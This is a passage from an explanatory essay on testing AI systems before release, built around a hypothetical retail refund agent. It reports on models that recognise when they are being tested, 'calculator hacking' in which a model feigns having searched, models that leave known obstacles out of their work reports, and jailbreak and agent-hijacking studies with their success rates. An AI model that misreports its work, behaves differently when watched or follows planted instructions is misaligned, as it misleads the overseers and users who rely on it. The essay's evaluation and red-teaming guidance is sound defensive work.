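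For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts, which are a fair test of the method because nobody could adjust them to fit the outcomes. However, these forecasts didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

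### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts taken from conversations where a model had misbehaved. The comparison covered the 13 cases in which the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult-prompt tests did so in 7.

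This comparison pools three releases, and only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the difficult-prompt tests predicted two. Three of the six misses by the difficult-prompt tests were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't predict any change. The simulation's advantage is also smaller when small changes are included. Across all 27 cases, it was right in 20 and the difficult-prompt tests were right in 16.

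A forecast that assumed no change from the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average by the scoring rule the team had registered. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use that split before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change. A no-change forecast is also bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates changed.

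OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The largest GPT-5.4 error was much worse. It involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the forecast was for a large improvement, but the behaviour became about three times as common. A developer that relied on this forecast might have dropped a safeguard it still needed.

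To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. A gap between the simulated and real rates on GPT-5.4's own conversations must come from the simulated environment, while a change in the simulated rate between the two sets of conversations comes from what users were asking. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

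The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from the software in the real product, and it has since fixed this. The fix is encouraging because engineers can correct an unrealistic environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. But the team can confirm that the large errors are gone only by making another set of forecasts before a release and checking them afterwards.

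### Rare harms, new uses and agents

Even a perfect simulation can reveal only behaviour that occurs in its sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist at the time. A new tool, a major news event or a change of season can alter what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more between weeks of the same release than between releases, though OpenAI's adjustments during each release may explain some of this. They now think it may be better to sample only the most recent traffic.

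Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because a task may involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that testers are trying to predict. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell a real run from a simulated one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

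The retailer has no earlier AI agent, but it has past conversations between customers and staff. Testers can replay each one up to the message where an employee decided on the refund, then let the agent take over. They also have to restore the order database to its state at that moment. Otherwise the agent will see that the customer already has the money and refuse, which would make it look stricter with honest customers, and better at avoiding wrong payments, than it really is.

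A company with no past conversations can try forecasting from public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using OpenAI's recent data. The retailer's forecasts would probably be less accurate, since few public conversations are about its products or refund policy.

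### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. If the refund agent checks the policy more carefully whenever a request looks artificial, tests with artificial requests will underestimate how often it makes incorrect payments.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

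| Measure | Traditional tests | Deployment simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It occasionally misclassified real conversations, often ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

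A model that can identify a test when asked may not behave differently in it. The other two measures are more relevant to behavior because they capture what the model was thinking about while it worked, but they miss any recognition it doesn't write down. GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier turns of the conversations it was replaying, whereas in a real forecast the candidate model would continue an older model's conversation and might notice the change in style. Despite these limitations, the gap between traditional tests and simulation is large enough to support using real conversations where possible.

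The retailer can apply this with little effort. A message from "Test Customer" about order 12345 is easy to recognise as a test. Testers should use real messages, replace the personal details with believable ones, and keep the spelling mistakes.

### Running silently beside the staff

In a silent parallel run, also called a shadow deployment, the new system works alongside the existing process. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in medicine, with the system's outputs recorded but not acted on at first. The parallel run exposes the system to kinds of questions and user behaviour that nobody anticipated.

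*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a case in which this helped immediately. Engineers had built an automatic checker for the output of a working AI agent. On its first day of silent running, the checker wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as a sign of fabricated text, a false alarm it would have raised every day. The engineers fixed the rule that day, and the checker raised no alarms in the next 26 days. This is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but a checker that never detected anything would also have raised none. The engineers needed separate tests with planted faults to show that it could detect real ones.

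For the refund agent, a silent run might last two weeks. The agent receives each new message when an employee does and records the refund it would pay, but its payment tool writes only to a test ledger. Unlike a replay, the silent run tests the agent with current products and promotions, and with the order database as it performs on a busy afternoon.

Checking the results takes the most work. In two weeks the agent would process about 46,000 requests, and if it disagreed with staff on 3% of them, someone would have to examine nearly 1,400 cases. The testers also need to check a sample of the cases where the agent and the employee agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

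A silent run can't show how customers respond to the agent, because they see only the employee's replies. If the agent asks for an order number, the customer never sees the question, and the conversation continues from the employee's reply instead. Tests with simulated customers can give a partial picture of how customers would respond before release, and a gradual release can show how real customers do.

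### Causing tool faults on purpose

Past traffic may contain few tool failures, so testers also cause some deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. Even rare faults can affect many requests. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets its fault rate per step, so longer tasks are more likely to meet at least one fault. If 1% of the refund agent's tool calls fail and each request needs five calls, about 4.9% of requests meet a fault, or 4,900 a month.

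Agents handle faults that produce an error message much better than faults that don't. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks, for a total of 1,920 runs, and injected a fault into one tool call in most of them. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. Even that figure overstates how often they detected the fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference. None of the six was a current flagship model, so newer agents may do better.

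Rabanser and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they injected faults at a rate of 20%, most of their 15 models performed almost as well as before. But these faults were failed tool calls and connection or login problems, which usually come with an error message. Together, the two studies suggest that testers should put more of their effort into wrong values that look right. For example, testers could make the lookup tool report that a customer paid $64 for a $46 order. If the agent refunds $64, the retailer should add a check to the payment tool, since Kraishan's result suggests that a reminder in the agent's instructions may not help.

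A missing confirmation is another fault to test in any system that moves money. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may pay again. Xu (2026) studied this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using actions such as updating support tickets. When a response went missing or arrived late, simpler setups repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while a setup with a full set of safeguards never repeated it.

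The safeguards include a record of each action before the system sends it, an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore repeats, and a check after a crash to find out what happened. Without that check, the system did not repeat any actions, but it could not tell in any of 100 known cases whether the original action had gone through. With all the safeguards in place, the system handled actions at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest setup. Xu's trials used constructed cases on single machines, so the rates may not carry over to a payment network.

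Still, a rough calculation shows why the retailer should run this test. Suppose the agent pays 60,000 refunds a month and one confirmation in 1,000 goes missing, or 60 a month. If the agent repeated two-thirds of those 60 payments, it would make 40 double refunds a month, and full release allows only 100 wrong refunds a month.

Testers should choose faults that resemble the ones their tools have in use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that connects agents to tools. It also varies whether a fault is permanent, brief or intermittent, which affects what the agent should do. According to the list of faults in *ReliabilityBench* (2026), retrying can get past a short timeout but not a suspended account.

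When a fault causes a failure, engineers need to reproduce the fault to know whether their repair works. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records real tool responses, then reruns the agent with one of them altered. Engineers can run the same fault again after a repair. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios. The failures usually involved confident use of wrong information, as Kraishan also found, and rarely involved a crash.

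### Trials with the people who will operate it

If the retailer requires employees to approve refunds above $50, those employees are part of the system. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, among the human causes of failure. They suggest measuring how often reviewers miss harmful actions, how often they override correct ones, and how long they spend. Review time matters to the retailer because the AI saves employees no time if checking a refund takes as long as handling the request themselves.

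The decision table requires staff to catch at least three in four wrong refunds above $50. To test this, the retailer plants wrong refunds in the approval queue and disables payment for them. If it plants 40, staff have to catch at least 35 to show with 95% confidence that their true catch rate is at least three in four. Staff whose true rate was exactly three in four would catch 35 or more only about 4% of the time.

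The planted refunds also have to be rare. If half the refunds in the queue are wrong, employees will soon expect errors and examine every case closely, which they won't do after months of mostly correct refunds. With one planted refund in every 50 approvals, the trial needs 2,000 approvals. Employees should work at their normal pace, with the same screen and agent explanations they'll see after release. The retailer can tell them that the trial includes planted errors, but not which cases they are.

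Even 40 planted refunds may provide less evidence than calculated. If two employees handle the whole queue and one of them approves everything, most of the misses come from one person's habit, and the result depends heavily on who was working that week. The retailer would learn more from ten employees who each saw four planted refunds.

### What 3,000 similar requests are worth

The same problem affects the replay of customer requests. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 replayed requests without a wrong refund. If the requests were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which just meets the threshold for full release.

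But these requests came in groups. Restoring the order database to an earlier time takes work, so the testers restored it only 300 times and replayed ten similar requests each time, such as ten complaints about the same late delivery. If the agent handles the first complaint correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so those nine add less evidence than nine unrelated requests would.

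Survey statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect. If each group contains *m* requests, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, then:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

A correlation of 0 means the results in a group are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 3,000 replays then count as about 3,000 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 1,070 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ 1,070, or about 0.28%.

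That is nearly three times the 0.1% threshold, so the result can't justify full release. It is below the 0.4% limit for release with staff approval of refunds above $50, so that option remains possible if staff catch enough of the wrong refunds.

Smaller groups would have given a better result for the same number of replays:

| Requests per group | Independent requests that 3,000 replays are worth | Bound on the failure rate | Clean replays needed for 0.1% |
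|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.12% | 3,600 |
| 5 | about 1,670 | 0.18% | 5,400 |
| 10 | about 1,070 | 0.28% | 8,400 |

The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 throughout. Testers can't confirm that figure from a clean run, because it has no failures to examine. They have to estimate it from failures of earlier versions of the agent, by checking how often one failure in a group came with others. If the correlation were 1, each group would count as a single request, and 3,000 clean replays would only show that the failure rate was below 1%.

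Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Li and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 runs of each task together, and Kraishan also resamples by task. Treating every run as independent would have made their results look more precise than they were.

Running 8,400 replays in groups of ten, at about $13 each, would cost around $112,000, which is more than the $80,000 that even a perfect test would be worth to the retailer. The retailer would do better to draw 3,000 requests individually at random from past traffic, which removes the grouping, and to automate restoring the database. The sample should cover a full year. If all the requests came from March, the retailer would learn little about how reliably the system works in the weeks after Christmas, when many more customers return gifts that someone else bought.

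## Third stage: testing against people who try to defeat the system

If the refund agent handles 3,000 independently sampled requests without a wrong payment, the retailer has good evidence about how it handles ordinary customers, but not about how it handles a fraudster, who learns from each reply what to try next. In the third stage, testers estimate how much work a fraudster would need to succeed, how much he could gain from a success, and how soon the retailer would stop him.

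### Why a low failure rate doesn't protect the agent

The reliability test estimates an average. If *P*(*x*) is the share of requests that are of kind *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the agent wrongly pays a request of that kind, then:

failure rate = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

A fraudster can ignore *P*(*x*) and search for the request with the largest *f*(*x*). Suppose one odd wording gets a wrong refund 90% of the time, but honest customers use it only once in 10 million requests. That wording adds less than one in 10 million to the failure rate, and a test of 3,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it deliberately and get a refund 90% of the time.

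Running a collection of known attacks only partly fills this gap. If the agent is tested on 500 known attacks and resists them all, the 3/*n* rule puts its failure rate below 0.6%, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection. The fraudster may have read that collection too, and if so, he will start with an attack that isn't in it.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how badly a developer can underestimate the danger of hijacking by running only known attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an agent in simulated workplaces where attackers had planted instructions in the data it read. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the simulated tasks to develop new attacks for this particular model. On tasks they had set aside, the success rate rose to 81%.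 The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the testers hadn't designed them for. The model dates from October 2024, so neither rate describes current agents.

Attackers can also retry. Across five attack tasks, CAISI found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so attacks must have failed nearly every time in some cases. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, so attack results, like reliability results, need a separate figure for each kind of harm.

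### Who is attacking, and what should stop them

Testers can't check a claim that the agent is "secure" unless the claim specifies against whom. Under UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind, and what it assumes about those attackers. AISI published the principles in February 2025 and expected to revise them, but its list of posts shows no newer edition.

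*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how specific such a description can be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

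For the refund agent, the retailer might write: "A fraudster working alone must not be able to get repeated refunds on goods he keeps. He can write simple programs, holds ten customer accounts, sees only what customers see, and will work for as long as he expects to make money." The retailer needs a separate requirement for an employee who approves refunds, since she could approve the fraudulent ones herself.

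The retailer then lists the safeguards that should stop this person. UK AISI distinguishes three kinds. Access safeguards keep attackers out of the system, system safeguards limit what they can do once inside, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. At the retailer, customers have to log in, the payment tool checks who owns the order and enforces the $200 cap, and an employee regularly compares refunds with returned parcels. Comparing this list with the description of the attacker shows that the login does nothing against a fraudster with his own accounts, so the retailer has to rely on the other safeguards.

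### Giving testers what the attacker would have

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test of misuse is informative only if the testers are better than the likely attackers at finding weaknesses. That is a realistic aim when the attacker is a lone fraudster, but most companies may not be able to achieve it against a well-funded state agency.

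Clymer and colleagues give their testers everything the novice would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish. The test is harsher than real use because testers may attempt the harmful requests in any order and start with the easiest, while a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular sequence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers can.

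Testers also need a reason to try hard. In the example safety case, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, while members of the public earn money only when they succeed. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others. None of the contractors should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder gains from a release. For the same reason, the retailer can exclude from the attack team anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

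The testers must be free to change their approach as they learn, over days and not just within one conversation. This makes repairs hard to assess. If engineers block the exact messages a tester used, the agent will pass a rerun of those messages even if the weakness remains. The retailer should give the repaired agent to the same tester, who will look for a way around the repair, and to someone who hasn't seen the first attack.

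### Measuring effort, reuse and repair

Whether anyone succeeded is often the least useful result. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore have given all these systems the same result.

Systems differ in how much effort it takes to defeat their safeguards. UK AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so these times don't show how long current products would resist. They also apply only to biological misuse, and AISI often found the same model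 much easier to defeat on other forbidden requests.

Testers should record the hours of everyone who tried, including those who failed. Suppose one of three testers defrauds the refund agent after 30 hours and the other two give up after 60 hours each. The team has spent 150 hours for one success, and that total is a better guide than 30 hours to how long an average fraudster would need. But if the method can spread, the retailer should plan around the 30 hours, because only one quick or lucky person has to find it before others can use it.

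The second measure is how widely a success can be reused. The fraudster may be able to repeat his method, give friends written instructions, or use it on another shop's agent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. They beat every model at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A retailer that chooses a weak model may therefore face attacks already developed against a stronger one. A retailer whose agent resists attacks copied from weaker products has little evidence that the agent is secure.

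The third measure is how long the developer takes to notice a successful attack and stop it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can repair a safeguard or cut off access. If it has published the model's weights, it can do neither, as UK AISI notes, and users can remove some safeguards cheaply. For such a release, the developer's safety argument has to depend on the first two measures alone.

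### From hours of effort to risk

Seven hours of effort may be a serious obstacle to someone planning a small fraud but a trivial one to someone planning a disaster. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends the example safety case as one way to connect effort with risk, so a developer can set a threshold for what testers measure.

Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards leave an attacker's plan unchanged and only slow it down. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests he has completed, *Q* the number he would complete per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the days he spends getting past safeguards to complete them. If *p*(*t*) is his chance of success after *t* days, then:

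*p* with safeguards (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards (*r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attempt takes 60 requests at two a day, or 30 days, and testers find that getting past the safeguards for all 60 takes another 50 days. The attacker then needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success he would have had in 30 without the safeguards. If 40 of every 100 would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5 for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get that far by seven-eighths. The developer combines such figures with the number of attempts per year and the damage a success would do to estimate the risk, then subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the assistant.

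The same model helps a developer decide how quickly it has to respond. In one simulation, which uses hypothetical figures, someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working overnight. Risk takes three months to cross the threshold because each attempt is slow, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would respond in time. A month would be far too long for harm that takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

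The weakest inputs are how many people would try to defeat the system and how long they would persist. Testers can't measure these, so experts have to guess, and Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise concludes that testers can already measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Real companies have published less than the example requires. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence for their biological safeguards, but not a full safety case.

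### Choosing the testers and what to tell them

Internal testers already know the system and can start immediately, but they may share the builders' blind spots and miss attacks the builders didn't anticipate when designing the safeguard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests using either a separate team of internal experts or outside partners.

Outside testers are more independent, but developers often give them limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. If an outside team fails to defeat a system after three days with an ordinary customer's access, the developer has learned little about what an attacker could do in three months. When deciding whether to release the system, the developer should treat this result as evidence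 about an attacker with the same limits, however well known the team is.

Telling testers how the safeguards work can make up for some of the time they lack. A fraudster might need weeks to work out that the payment tool checks who owns an order, but the retailer can tell a tester in a minute. If informed testers fail, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if uninformed testers fail. If informed testers succeed quickly, the retailer still doesn't know how long an outsider would take. It can find out by giving one tester the full description and another nothing. The difference between their times shows how much the agent's security depends on keeping the description secret, and a leak would remove that protection.

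For tests of dangerous knowledge, the developer also has to decide whether testers may know the correct answers. Clymer and colleagues describe three versions. In the most realistic, testers don't know the answers and lose something for each wrong one they submit, as an attacker who followed bad advice would. In the middle version, they can submit answers without penalty, but only once every five minutes. In the harshest, they know the correct answers and can tell when the model is wrong. This version suits long-running programmes, in which testers eventually meet questions they have already answered. The retailer doesn't face this decision, because a fraudster can see whether the money arrived.

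### Testing safeguards separately and together

Some safeguards make others harder to measure. If the developer bans testers every few hours, the testers spend their time opening accounts and learn little about the filters. Clymer and colleagues solve this by running two tests. In the main one, testers see a notice when they would have been banned, but they can continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer then adds the time for replacing accounts to the time spent in the main test. A tester who needed 40 hours and would have received six bans, each taking 5 hours to get around, has an effort score of 70 hours.

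Adding times in this way is reasonable when the two obstacles are unrelated, but it can go wrong when one trick defeats both. Suppose the refund agent accepts 10% of a fraudster's claims above $50, and staff reviewing the accepted claims miss a quarter of them. If the mistakes are independent, 2.5% of the claims get through. But the staff read the agent's explanation, and a story good enough to convince the agent may also convince them. If staff miss every claim the agent accepts, the rate is 10%, four times as high.

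Engineers can test each safeguard separately to find which one to repair, but the release decision depends on how the safeguards perform together. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that developers should report results for each major version they offer, since a model may have different safeguards for different customers. For the retailer, full release and release with approval above $50 are two such versions, and each needs its own attack test.

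The GovAI report also recommends publishing how often safeguards block harmless requests. A stricter check on refund claims will stop some honest customers along with the fraudsters, so after each repair the retailer should repeat the part of the reliability test that counts needless refusals and see whether they are still below 2%.

### How long a fraud can run

The retailer's decision table refers to an "agreed effort" for the attack test but gives no number. The retailer can work out a number from what a fraudster stands to gain.

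Suppose the first successful attack takes 30 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, or $3,000. If each fraudulent refund yields $200, the fraudster breaks even after 15 refunds. If his ten accounts let him claim 10 refunds a day, the retailer has a day and a half to stop him before he reaches that point.

| Days until the retailer stops the fraud | Refunds paid | Fraudster's profit after 30 hours of work | Work at which he would only break even |
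|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −$1,000 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 30 | $3,000 | 60 hours |
| 14 | 140 | $25,000 | 280 hours |
| 30 | 300 | $57,000 | 600 hours |

Halving the time it takes to detect the fraud deters this fraudster as much as doubling the work he has to do. It may also be much easier, because the retailer controls its own accounts but can only guess what he will try next.

To find the fraud, the retailer has to match refunds with returned parcels, because counting refunds won't reveal it. An agent that pays 60,000 refunds a month pays about 2,000 a day, so 10 more would fall within the ordinary variation. If the retailer does this matching once a month, a fraud can run for 30 days. To measure its detection time before release, the retailer can have testers submit fraudulent claims without telling the staff on duty, and send the payments to a test ledger. The clock starts at the first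 paid claim and stops when someone switches off the agent or sends every refund to staff for approval, even if a permanent repair comes later.

The last column of the table gives the agreed effort. If detection takes three days, the retailer gives each of three testers 60 hours. If a tester had the same chance of success in every hour and took 60 hours on average to succeed, all three would fail only 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule. Real testers learn as they go and run out of ideas, so the 5% is approximate.

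The 30-hour attack falls within those 60 hours, so the retailer would hold the agent. With detection in one day, each tester would get 20 hours, and the 30-hour attack would fall outside the agreed effort. The plan is still strict, because if the average time to success were 30 hours, at least one of three testers would succeed within 20 hours about 86% of the time. Faster detection also makes the test cheaper. Three testers cost $6,000 if detection takes one day, $18,000 if it takes three, and $84,000 if it takes 14, which is more than the $80,000 the retailer calculated earlier for a perfect test.

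A lower payment limit gives the retailer more time to notice the fraud. At just under $50 a refund, the fraudster needs about 60 refunds to recover his $3,000. If each claim also costs him $20 in delivery charges and new accounts, he needs about 100, which takes ten days at his usual pace. With the same costs, he would need only 17 refunds at $200. Even with the lower limit, he makes a profit if nobody notices the fraud for a month.

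This calculation assumes that the fraudster keeps his method to himself. Someone who copies it from a forum has done no work and profits from the first refund. If 10 people copy it and each claims 10 refunds a day, they take $20,000 in a day, the retailer's entire loss budget for the month. The retailer should therefore block any method its testers find, even one that would earn a lone fraudster too little to justify the work of discovering it.

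A fraudster can also make his effort worthwhile by stealing from several victims. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, analysed thieves who use one weakness against many organisations that have installed the same product. If ten shops use the same vendor's agent, two refunds from each are enough to make the fraudster's 30 hours of work worthwhile, and detection within a day at any single shop won't deter him. Schechter and Smith show that such organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other. The retailer could do this through a contract that requires the vendor to warn every customer as soon as one reports a fraud.

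### What a failed attack establishes, and for how long

The retailer needs to know whether fraud will pay, and for that it can use a narrow claim: "Between 2 and 13 March, three experienced testers, each with 60 hours, ten accounts and a full description of the safeguards, found no repeatable way to obtain a wrong refund from version 14." Some critics argue that failing to break a system proves nothing, since the next person may succeed, but the retailer doesn't need an unbreakable agent.

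The testers' failure to defeat the agent is stronger evidence that its safeguards work if they were likely to find any weakness that existed, as in the first stage's tests for hidden abilities. The retailer can check this by switching off one safeguard in a copy of the agent without telling the testers. If none of them notices in 60 hours, their failure against the real version is weak evidence. It is better evidence, at least about weaknesses of that kind, if all three find the gap on the first day.

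The claim also may not hold after the system changes. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired when the model, its documents or its tools change, and recommend retesting whatever the change affects. Even an upgrade to a more capable model needs a new attack test, because UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with differences in one accounting for about 10% of the variation in the other.

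Attackers can improve even if the agent stays the same. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect a system. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do part of the search, an estimate of 30 expert hours at $100 each may soon be far too high.

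Release also increases the number of people trying to defeat the system. Suppose again that success takes 60 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. If 100 curious customers each try for one hour, there is an 81% chance that at least one succeeds. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep testing after release, with testers who may search for months and buy attacks from others.

The retailer can write the expiry conditions into the plan next to the result. The March result might lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the vendor updates the model, an engineer changes a tool, the refund policy changes, or another shop reports a fraud against a similar agent. When it lapses, the head of operations can pay for a new attack test or send every refund to staff for approval until she has a new result.

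## Turning the results into a release decision

By 14 March, the testers have finished all three stages, and the head of operations has these results for version 14 of the refund agent:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Easy requests handled correctly | 50 of 50, after one repair |
| Wrong refunds | 1 in 3,000 requests, drawn individually from past traffic |
| Valid requests refused | 1.2% |
| Planted wrong refunds above $50 that staff caught | 36 of 40 |
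| Another customer's order revealed | Never |
| Repeatable ways to obtain a wrong refund | None found by three testers with 60 hours each |

The decision table rules out full release, which requires a rate of at most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests. The test found one wrong refund in 3,000 independent requests, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.6 per 1,000. Release with human approval of refunds above $50 is still possible, because staff caught at least 35 of the planted refunds, as the plan required. However, the table covers each result separately, and the head of operations also needs to know whether the results are acceptable together.

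### Combining several results

The simplest rule is that a system must pass the test for every criterion. Suppose the retailer's agent is unacceptable on one criterion, and such an agent has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that criterion. Its chance of passing every test is then also at most 5%, however many other criteria there are.

Planners who add blocking criteria should expect to hold back more good systems. If an acceptable agent passes each of ten independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

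A weighted score avoids some of these false alarms by letting a strength make up for a weakness. That is sensible where the retailer would accept the trade, such as a few more needless refusals in exchange for much faster replies. But a weighted score can also hide a disqualifying result. Suppose the retailer scores the agent from 0 to 1 on each measure, gives measure *i* a weight *w*ᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, and releases the agent if the weighted total is at least *T*. An agent that scores 0 on measure *i* and 1 on everything else has a total of 1 − *w*ᵢ. A measure can therefore block the release by itself only if:

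*w*ᵢ > 1 − *T*

With a pass mark of 0.9, the agent can fail completely on any one measure that has a weight of 10% or less and still pass. If eleven measures share the weight equally, none of them can block the release alone. An agent that revealed a stranger's order in every conversation would pass if it did well enough on the other ten. Adding measures makes this worse, because each new one reduces the weight of the others.

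Real test results can hide problems in the same way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings about two models it released in November 2026. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An average across those tests might have shown almost no change, though anyone who relies on the models' reports would want to know about the omissions.

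Rules for automated driving have a similar gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN and EU regulations it examined both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. It remains unclear how a developer should handle concerns that net accident statistics leave out. For example, a fleet could have fewer crashes overall than human drivers but hit more cyclists.

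The retailer can combine the two rules by using blocking criteria for failures that no benefit could offset, then weighing the remaining results. Even then, results that pass separately can fail together if the losses come out of the same budget. At a rate of 1.6 per 1,000, the agent would make 160 wrong refunds a month. If staff catch three in four of the large ones, the average cost is at most $50, for a total of at most $8,000. Suppose ten people also learn a fraud that the testers missed. Each claims ten refunds a day of just under $50, and the retailer takes three days to stop them, so they collect about $15,000. Each loss is within the $20,000 budget, but together they could reach about $23,000.

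### Making a safety case

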